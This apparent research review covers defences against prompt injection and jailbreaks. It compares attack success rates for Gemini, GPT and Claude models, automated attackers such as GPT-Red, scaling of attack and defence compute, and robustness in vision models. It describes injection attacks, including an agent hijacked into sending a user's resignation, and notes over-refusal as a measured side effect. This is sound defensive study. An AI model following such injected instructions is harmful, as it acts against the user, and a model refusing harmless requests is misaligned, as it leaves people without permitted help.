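$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} L(\theta,\,x\oplus a,\,y)\Big].$$

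Here *x* is the user's task with its material, *a* is the hostile text, ⊕ stands for inserting *a* into *x*, and *y* is the proper response. Because 𝒜 contains any text an attacker could write, developers cannot search it by small gradient steps the way PGD searches pixel values. They replace the maximum with the worst attacks their testers have found so far, and success against those attacks does not guarantee success against others.

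Training on attack prompts also avoids the extra passes of adversarial pretraining, because it adds examples only to post-training. Most of the additional work is finding the attacks.

### Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed account. Shi and colleagues wrote a varied set of conversations in which Gemini uses tools such as email and has access to private information. They then used automated attacks to insert hostile instructions into the conversations and kept the instructions that worked.

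To get an example of good behaviour for each successful attack, Google ran Gemini again with an added warning not to reveal private information and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A second model checked that each response carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. Because the responses came from Gemini itself, they stayed close to its usual output, which reduced the risk of damaging its other abilities. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example responses.

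The table gives the percentage of attacks that extracted a passport number. Each of the three automated methods searched for attacks against the model under test. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
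| Calendar, TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Some of the protection carried over to the unfamiliar tool, but TAP still succeeded there almost every time. The training data included attacks from all three methods, so the results do not show how well Gemini 2.5 would resist a different kind of attack.

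Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust on an easier test. Shi and colleagues also tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the further tests.

Against TAP, the strongest attack, a simple instruction was more effective than training. Adding the warning about private information to Gemini 2.0's prompt cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool to 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate for Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. But a product cannot always include such a warning, because users sometimes want an assistant to pass on private details.

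The two models differ in more than their safety training, so the table does not isolate the effect of that training. But general progress is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Shi and colleagues had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and had seen no comparable gains in robustness as the models became more capable. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

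They found no noticeable loss of performance on other tasks, and they write that this is why Google included the data in Gemini's training. As evidence, they cite a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash that scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers, level with other top models. The score rules out serious damage, but a loss of a point or two on some benchmark could have gone unnoticed because they do not report scores for the same model trained without the attack data.

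The result is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which applies when attacked inputs look exactly like ordinary ones from another class. An instruction in a stranger's email usually differs from a user's request, so a good enough model can follow the request and ignore the email's instruction. A conflict could still arise when the two are hard to distinguish, such as when a user wants the assistant to follow the directions in an attached form.

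### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI used such training for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. When Atlas launched in October 2025, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that OpenAI had trained the model by rewarding it for ignoring malicious instructions, as Fortune (2025) reported. He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a language model that the company had trained with reinforcement learning to attack its browser agent. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent on the attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users, but did not publish attack success rates from before and after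 this training.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacker that learns alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still complete the user's task. Requiring them to complete the task keeps them from winning by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used it to generate attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used weaker predecessors for every production model since GPT-5.3.

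GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of new test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the prompt itself. One class of attack that had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time now works less than 10% of the time. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

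OpenAI writes that general capabilities were unaffected and that tests showed no increase in excessive refusals, but its announcement gives no scores for either. The claim is plausible given how the company rewarded the defenders, but without scores outsiders cannot tell whether there were small losses.

A competitor's test found much less progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results on a benchmark of indirect injections that the security firm Gray Swan built with developers and the British and American government AI institutes. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time and against its predecessor, GPT-5.5, 20.8% of the time. Both companies' results could be true, because OpenAI's sixfold improvement concerns direct injections and an earlier baseline, while the benchmark contains attacks chosen because they work on many models.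 Still, training against one attacker evidently gave little extra protection against these attacks.

The weakness against indirect injections may have persisted into the next generation. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections in its October tests but 97.13% of indirect ones, which means about one in 35 indirect injections succeeded.

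### Anthropic's Claude models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it said that it places hostile instructions in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. In a browser test, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of cases, compared with 13.8% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5.

Opus 5, from July 2026, improved further on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The percentages below come from Anthropic's system card, and lower is better in the first five rows. The attack tests used extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts.

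| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Coding, attempts that succeed | 7.03 | 0.56 |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface, attempts that succeed | 7.14 | 0.54 |
| Web browsing, attempts that succeed | 31.5 | 3.70 |
| Harmless questions about elections, refused | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Malicious coding requests, refused | 89.42 | 89.00 |
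| Harmless or dual-use security requests in coding, completed | 99.82 | 99.82 |

Attack success fell by more than half in every test, with no sign of extra refusals. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 is substantially more capable than Opus 4.8 in all areas. The comparison shows that a developer can improve robustness and capability together. As with Gemini, however, the two releases differ in many ways, so much larger gains from other changes could hide a small loss of capability from the safety training.

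Results from other Claude models show that these qualities are only loosely connected. Mythos 5 performs about as well as Opus 5 or better on many capability tests, but 29.7% of the browser attacks against it succeeded. Only 0.93% succeeded against Sonnet 5, but it completed only 91.55% of the harmless or dual-use security requests. Its training may have made it too cautious, although Opus 5's results suggest that a model can resist attacks without being too cautious.

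### Repeated and unfamiliar attacks

Low success rates for single attempts can be misleading, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so attempts are not independent. The model seems to resist some attacks or tasks consistently, while others remain open to an attacker who keeps trying.

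The setting matters as much as the number of attack attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

Attackers can also adapt over several turns of a conversation. The network company Cisco tested 15 commercial models, and SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports the results. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time in a single message and 24.7% of the time over several. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%.

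Old tests also become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the browser evaluation from the Chrome extension's pilot no longer produces any successful attacks on Opus 5, even without extra safeguards. The newer browser test in the table still produces successful attacks.

### How attack and defence scale

Companies do not publish enough about their training runs to show whether more compute favours the attacker or the defender. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied this with open models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The team, led from the research organisation FAR.AI, used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. An attack counted as successful if it made a model misclassify an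 example it had previously got right.

Increasing a model's size did not by itself reliably make it harder to attack. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, but more compute overall because each example required more computation.

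The next question was how much additional compute an attacker needs when the defender trains for longer. For a fixed attack success rate of 2%, the relationship on the spam task was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, or

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s},\qquad s<1.$$

If the slope *s* were 0.5, a defender who doubled training compute would force the attacker to use 1.41 times as much compute. An attacker who also doubled compute would more than keep up. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so attackers kept the advantage.

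The trend across model sizes was more encouraging for defenders, because the whole line moved in their favour as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking could eventually take more compute than defending. That is a long extrapolation, because their largest adversarially trained model had under 12 billion parameters and today's leading models are far larger. The slope also describes only how attack and defence compute grow relative to each other. A developer trains a model once, while an attacker may have to spend compute on each new target, so some attacks could be too expensive to be worthwhile even with a slope below 1.

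Protection again depended on how closely an attack resembled those used in training. When Howe and colleagues moved the hostile text slightly within the input, larger models resisted it fairly well, but no model reliably resisted it in a very different position. The main attack also used the model's internal gradients, which outsiders cannot normally obtain for a closed assistant.

Howe and colleagues measured the same narrow classifiers before and after adversarial training and found that accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. This before-and-after comparison is the most direct evidence of the training's side effects, but it doesn't show how adversarial training affects a chat model's reasoning or general knowledge.

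### Latent adversarial training

Howe and colleagues point out that defenders could find attacks with less compute by perturbing a model's internal representations. This is latent adversarial training, which brings back the small gradient-guided perturbation. If *h* is the part of the network up to some hidden layer and *g* is the rest, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

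In safety training, *x* is a harmful request and *y* is a refusal. The perturbation δ pushes the model's internal state towards compliance, as a jailbreak would, and the model learns to refuse anyway. The developer does not have to find a jailbreak that produces this state, so the method might protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

*Latent-space adversarial training* can also target particular features. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) describes a version that suppresses the internal features associated with refusal and trains the model to refuse without them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, covering six kinds of attack as well as general knowledge, conversation and compliance with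 harmless requests. A related method perturbs the word embeddings, as FreeLB does, but its purpose is to strengthen refusals.

No released frontier model is known to have used either approach. Shi and colleagues cite both as alternatives, but they trained Gemini on attacks written in text, and OpenAI and Anthropic also describe training on text attacks. "Academic only" is the best provisional grade, although a company could use latent perturbations without disclosing it. Text attacks are more practical for training agents because a developer can observe a whole task and reward the agent for finishing it.

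### The effect on capability

Training on text attacks has the highest adoption grade, "in a released frontier recipe", at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its purpose was always robustness, and Shi and colleagues cite the early work on adversarial images as its background. Any gain in general performance would therefore count fully as capability spillover.

Training on attacks has shown no gain in general capability. The developers report unchanged general performance, but their evidence is too coarse to exclude a small loss, and they have a commercial interest in reporting none. Shi and colleagues themselves cite several academic studies in which adversarial fine-tuning caused a small but noticeable drop in usefulness. Microsoft describes balancing safety and helpfulness as a key technical challenge in developing *MAI-Thinking-1*, which suggests that avoiding such losses takes deliberate effort.

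The training also uses resources that could have gone into improving capability. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs. Overall, the direct effect on general capability is probably close to zero, with a small loss more likely than a gain.

Safer products could still speed up AI development indirectly. Shi and colleagues expect agents without good protection to be usable in fewer settings, and Anthropic writes that progress against prompt injection informed its decision to offer its Chrome extension to more customers. More customers bring in more revenue, which can pay for larger training runs. Someone might also argue that an agent that finishes its work despite hostile web pages is more capable.

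Neither effect is capability spillover as defined here. Resistance to hostile text is the robustness the training was meant to produce, and counting it as capability too would make every successful defence a spillover. The commercial effect is real but should be counted separately, since anything that makes a product more attractive, such as a lower price or a better interface, also brings in revenue.

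Adversarial training also accounts for only a limited share of that commercial effect. In Anthropic's browser test, better filters around the older Sonnet 4 cut the attack success rate from 13.8% to 2.0%. The more robust Opus 4.5 had a rate of 8.0% without filters. OpenAI released Atlas while describing prompt injection as unsolved, so at least one company did not wait for robust models before selling agents.

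## Robustness scores across models: what scale supplied on its own

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic train their assistants on attack prompts, but most other robustness methods don't appear in any published recipe for a frontier model. Developers may not have needed them because larger models and broader training data already provided much of the robustness they wanted. If so, more capable models should generally be more robust, whether or not their developers used a robustness method. Several studies have compared enough finished models to test this.

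### Ranking models by capability and by robustness

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, and it included Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on AugMix and ImageNet-A. For language models, the method goes as follows:

1. Test a set of models on several capability benchmarks and put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, and analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately.
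2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores vary more.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by a safety benchmark on which higher means safer, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

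For *n* models without ties, this rank correlation (Spearman's) is

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. It is 1, or 100%, if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

The first component captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models, so a single number describes their general ability fairly well. Scores ranged from −7.56 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. For image models, Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy instead. The table gives their correlations for robustness tests in per cent, and its language-model figures are for chat models.

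| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 97.9 | |
| ANLI | Inference questions written to fool models of the time | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| AdvGLUE | GLUE questions with typing errors, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same idea with stronger attacks | 45.8 | 48.5 |
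| GCG | Jailbreaks found by gradient search over tokens | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8 | −22.5 |
| PGD on ImageNet | Pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255 | −41.8 | |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average, so ANLI is hardly distinguishable from a capability test. AdvGLUE's attacks probably explain little of its correlation with capability, because the ordinary GLUE questions correlated with capability at 61.7%.

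ImageNet-A and ANLI have such high correlations partly because researchers built both from examples that particular older models had failed on. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They describe a similar case with SWAG, a language test. The best model scored 59% when the test was released, and two months later BERT scored 86%, one point above a human expert.

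Jailbreak tests instead measure whether an assistant refuses a request that it may be able to carry out, and greater ability does not determine whether it will refuse. All three jailbreak sets consisted of prompts prepared in advance and transferred to the models under test, so attacks tailored to each model do not explain the low correlations.

Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in RuLES, which tests whether a model follows simple rules. The correlation between score and capability was 41.6% in the basic version and 16.1% when the user tried to trick the model into breaking a rule.

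The negative correlations for jailbreaks are only weak evidence that capability makes models easier to attack. With 26 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 39% in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for TAP is that large. The models are also not independent, because eight are different sizes of Qwen1.5. The safer reading is that scale did not make models more resistant to jailbreaks.

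### Why the PGD correlation is negative

The −41.8% for PGD comes from 63 adversarially trained networks, while the ImageNet-A figure comes from a different set of mostly ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues could not have learned much by ranking ordinary networks on PGD robustness, because almost all would have scored close to zero. OpenAI's CLIP scored 0% against changes half as large, so training on 400 million images had given it no protection against this kind of attack.

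Of the 63 networks, 51 are versions of four architectures, retrained with different limits on the perturbation. A higher limit generally makes a network more robust and less accurate on ordinary images, so a set built this way tends to show a negative correlation between the two, whatever the effect of scale. The invented figures below illustrate this, with each cell giving clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent.

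| Attack used in training | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 / 10 | 77 / 14 |
| Medium | 64 / 30 | 71 / 36 |
| Strong | 55 / 40 | 62 / 46 |

The large network is better on both measures in every row, yet the rank correlation across all six is −66%.

This also explains an apparent conflict with AdvXL, in which clean and robust accuracy rose together. Wang and colleagues scaled up one recipe, enlarging the network and the dataset while still training against attacks. The networks in *Safetywashing* differ mainly in the strength of the attacks they were trained against. The −41.8% correlation shows that the more accurate networks in that collection tended to be less robust, but it is no evidence that larger networks are harder to make robust.

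### Natural shifts and the breadth of training data

Scale did far more against natural distribution shifts. The models Taori and colleagues tested included 78 ordinary ImageNet networks, 86 trained or designed with a robustness method, and 30 trained on much more data. Among the ordinary networks, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, so a developer who raised ImageNet accuracy by any means could expect better results on the shifted images too.

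Most robustness methods added no effective robustness, meaning accuracy above what ordinary networks with the same ImageNet accuracy reach. A model's effective robustness to one type of disturbance was also hardly related to its effective robustness to another. The correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for PGD attacks.

Adversarial training appeared to help with small changes between video frames, where such networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. But Taori and colleagues also computed relative robustness,

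$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f),$$

which compares a network *f*′ trained with a method to the same network *f* trained without it. For ResNet-50 this averaged −8.5 points. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy between frames, but they started so much lower that the ordinary network was still right more often.

ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures, is an exception. Among networks trained without extra data, one trained with AdvProp had the highest accuracy, 57.8%, and an effective robustness of 7.5 points. DeepAugment combined with AugMix reached 11.2 points. A network trained with PGD reached 22.7 points and also beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7. Some robustness methods therefore provided robustness that greater accuracy alone did not, but developers still left them out.

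Extra training data gave small and uneven gains in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 scored 2.1 points, the largest Noisy Student network scored 1.1, and a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images scored −0.2.

Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but OpenAI's CLIP models, released in 2021, lose about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of this smaller drop.

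Fang and colleagues used earlier experiments to rule out the number of training images as the explanation for the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Taori and colleagues had trained on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, which lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained the same type of image network once with this text and once with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far less than CLIP's.

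The wording of prompts at test time did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Some prompts seemed to raise effective robustness only because they lowered accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses, the type of objective CLIP uses, gained little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness was its training distribution. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on about 15 million Flickr images without any text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using those names as ordinary class labels and no language model. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, while a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were clearly more robust than networks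 trained on ImageNet would be at the same accuracy.

These models are weak compared with OpenAI's, which reach about 76% on ImageNet. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test on its training images, because they are private. The controlled comparisons point to data more than to the other candidate causes of CLIP's robustness, though *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause as an open question.

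"Scale" therefore covers two effects. Training on more images of the same kind makes a network more accurate, and its accuracy under shift rises too. Training on a broader range of images raises accuracy under shift by more than the gain in ordinary accuracy would predict. Developers who collected web data to improve capability got both effects without adopting anything from robustness research. WiSE-FT was still useful because fine-tuning on ImageNet removed some of the robustness gained from the broad data.

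### Model size and dataset size in 36 vision models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images to measure the effect of scale. Their six kinds of "attack" were colour changes, two types of geometric mask, manipulations with objects from the COCO dataset, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None was computed from a model's gradients, so most are closer to corruptions and distribution shifts than to adversarial examples. An attack succeeded when a model misclassified an altered image whose original it had classified correctly.

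On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. These come from two separate fits, and each partly captures the other's effect because the larger models had generally seen more data. The correlation between the two quantities was 0.59. Fitted together, they gave

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

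By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images without enlarging the model would lower the success rate by only 2 points, while going from 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters would lower it by 27 points. Both ranges are roughly those covered by the study. Neither coefficient can be precise, because the formula is based on 36 models and its two predictors are related.

The tiny coefficient for data agrees with the finding that the number of images matters little by itself. DINOv2, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest success rate at 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images did not quite match it. Most CLIP models did worse than their dataset sizes predicted, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of web data.

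Zimmerli and colleagues found that model size had a strong effect on robustness, while OpenAI found, in a result Fang and colleagues cite, that size did not affect the robustness of CLIP models. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the studies use different measures. OpenAI measured effective robustness, which removes the benefit of being more accurate in general. Zimmerli and colleagues made no such correction, so a larger model that is simply better at recognising objects also looks more robust.

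Targeted training could still substitute for scale when the disturbance was known in advance. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images with geometric masks, and the model came close to human accuracy on them, roughly matching a DINOv2 model more than three times its size. The improvement carried over to masks of other shapes but not to unfamiliar colours. Developers of general-purpose models seldom know which disturbance to train for, which favours a broadly capable model.

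### Language models since 2024

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared systems' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

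AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. The time an expert needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart. The companies had added both safety training and separate monitoring between the two releases, so model training explains only part of the increase.

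Comparing models within one family removes many of the differences between developers. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports tests on Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Over this range, the compute needed for a GCG attack grew about 20-fold, but for the JailBroken attack it grew only 2.8-fold, and that attack's success rate fell only from 99% to 94%. Much of the 20-fold increase may arise because each pass through the largest model takes about 14 times as much computation as a pass through the smallest.

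*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of them known to have had adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and inserting sentences into the text fooled the larger models more often. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that size alone does not reliably improve robustness.

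*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven open models and found weak evidence that larger models resist attacks better. The rank correlation between parameter count and attack success was −64%, but with so few models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in eight. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral but only 30.8% of the time on a Llama model less than half its size. Adding a reminder to the prompt to behave responsibly cut the success rate by 40 percentage points on both models where it was tested, a larger difference than size made in most of these comparisons.

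Changing the safety data has a similarly large effect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares small models with the same pretraining data recipe but different safety training. Average vulnerability was 0.49 with one set of safety data and 0.25 with the other, although the researchers had predicted the second set would leave the models more vulnerable.

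### Where scale explains low adoption

The explanation fits natural shifts and ordinary corruptions best. Developers of web-trained image models could get more robustness from broader data and bigger networks than from most of the specialised methods, and they wanted the data and the size anyway. This probably reduced interest in augmentations such as AugMix and DeepAugment after 2021. The explanation fits the earlier ImageNet recipes less well. Their developers, who were competing mainly on ordinary accuracy, left these methods out even though they had only 1.28 million photographs.

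Scale did not make models resistant to jailbreaks, and companies adopted training on attacks. This fits the explanation that companies adopt robustness techniques where scale does not provide robustness. Pixel attacks are an exception, because scale did not provide resistance to them either, yet no leading image recipe is known to include adversarial training for robustness. The loss of accuracy on clean images, the extra compute and weak customer demand better explain that case.

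None of these correlations measures how a technique affected capability. PGD robustness correlates negatively with accuracy in *Safetywashing*, but AdvProp used PGD attacks to raise clean accuracy. Similarly, the 97.9% correlation for ImageNet-A does not mean that a method which improves ImageNet-A scores will also improve ordinary accuracy, because larger networks and better data could raise both.

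The effect of a technique that every developer uses would not show up in a comparison across models. If random cropping added two points to each of 60 networks, neither their ranking nor the correlation would change. Developers with the most compute also tend to have better data and more staff to tune their recipes, so even a technique found only in the best models may have contributed nothing. Ablations, like those for AdvProp, DeiT and VILLA, avoid these problems.

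## How large the capability spillover has been

Estimating capability spillover requires combining controlled experiments with evidence of adoption. The estimate also depends on whether making a model more reliable counts as a capability gain, which safety researchers dispute.

### Usefulness and general capability

One view is that robustness work is capabilities research whenever it improves practical systems. Unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many applications, so a method that reduces it makes their products more valuable. More generally, machine-learning researchers make much of their progress by solving problems that people already have. Many safety problems are among these, so work on them usually has some side effect on capability.

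This view does not imply that safety researchers should avoid robustness. Its supporters treat the choice as a trade-off. If a project brings *S* units of safety and *C* units of capability, its value is

$$V=S-X\,C,$$

where *X* is the harm done by one unit of capability, measured in units of safety. A project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capability is better than one with 1 unit of safety and no capability as long as *X* is below 9. A rule against all side effects would reject the first project even if *X* were tiny.

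The opposing view is that commercial value differs from general capability, which covers skills that help with almost any task, such as prediction, reasoning and planning. An assistant that resists attacks may sell better without improving at any of these. An objection based on commercial value would also apply to public discussion of AI risk, which draws attention and investment to AI, but few people concerned about the risk would stop discussing it for that reason.

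Supporters of this second view judge a field by its results. ImageNet accuracy is the usual measure of general capability for image models. If adversarial robustness became the best way to raise it, many capabilities researchers would enter the field, and safety researchers should work on something else.

AdvProp used adversarial training to set an ImageNet record in 2019. This came close to a real test of whether the technique would spread, but leading developers did not take it up. Judged by adoption, adversarial training on images did not become capabilities research. However, adoption is only a good measure of large effects. Developers might ignore a small gain that takes a lot of compute, and several small gains could still add up.

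Intuition is a poor guide to separating safety improvements from capability improvements. Ren and colleagues use the term "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that raise safety disproportionately compared with a system's other qualities. They point out that in ordinary computing, people can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. They found it difficult to predict which AI safety benchmarks would track capability because the two kinds of improvement are so intertwined.

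In their results across chat models, capability had a 62.1% correlation with scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and a 78.7% correlation with scores on MT-Bench, where language models grade conversations. Popular models therefore tend to be capable, but a single technique can raise popularity without raising capability. For example, NEFTune made answers much more popular with judges but left scores on knowledge and reasoning tests about the same.

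The estimates below cover only the effect on general capability.

### Robustness that lags behind performance

FAR.AI argues instead, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), that worst-case robustness, or performance on the most damaging inputs, may continue to lag behind average performance even in very capable systems. The main example is KataGo, a program that plays Go. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the compute used for KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo 97% of the time. They had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because such programs are designed to resist an opponent.

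FAR.AI also describes a "robustness tax", the ordinary performance that a developer gives up for robustness. DensePure, a 2022 defence with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to an image, classified 84% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Ordinary networks had reached that level in 2018, so a developer who used DensePure would have given up about four years of progress in accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary network scored 91.0% by the time FAR.AI was writing.

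FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never do. "Solved" here means only that attackers cannot in practice exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. These subjective estimates predate the recent progress in training assistants on attack prompts. Dan Hendrycks, who worked on AugMix, wrote on the forum LessWrong, as Dan H, that he had come to see robustness as much more tractable for language models, though progress in vision was "extraordinarily slow".

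If worst-case robustness does lag, dedicated research on it has a safety value that general capabilities research cannot provide. This raises *S* in the trade-off above without changing *C*.

FAR.AI's argument also suggests a possible source of larger spillover. Many training methods rely on a helper model, such as the reward model in RLHF, whose weaknesses lead to reward hacking. If the reward model were hard to exploit, a developer could run reinforcement learning for longer before the answers deteriorated, and the finished model would be better at ordinary tasks. Supporters of either view would have to count that as a capability gain. WARM is an early attempt at such a reward model.

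### Compute-equivalent gain

The experiments in the preceding sections report accuracy, benchmark scores, win rates and training steps, which nobody can add up directly. Compute-equivalent gain, of which Microsoft's efficiency gain is one form, puts them on one scale. For a given level of performance *q*, it is

$$G=\frac{C_0(q)}{C_1(q)}.$$

where *C*₀ is the compute that the existing recipe needs and *C*₁ the compute needed with the new method. *C*₁ includes everything the method adds to training, so a method can improve accuracy and still have a gain below 1.

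For example, EfficientNet-B6 trained with one-step AdvProp was about as accurate as B7 trained normally, but took 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute to train. The gain is therefore between 0.67 and 0.77, and a gain below 1 is a loss. The smaller network saves compute only when it is run, and this measure counts only training compute.

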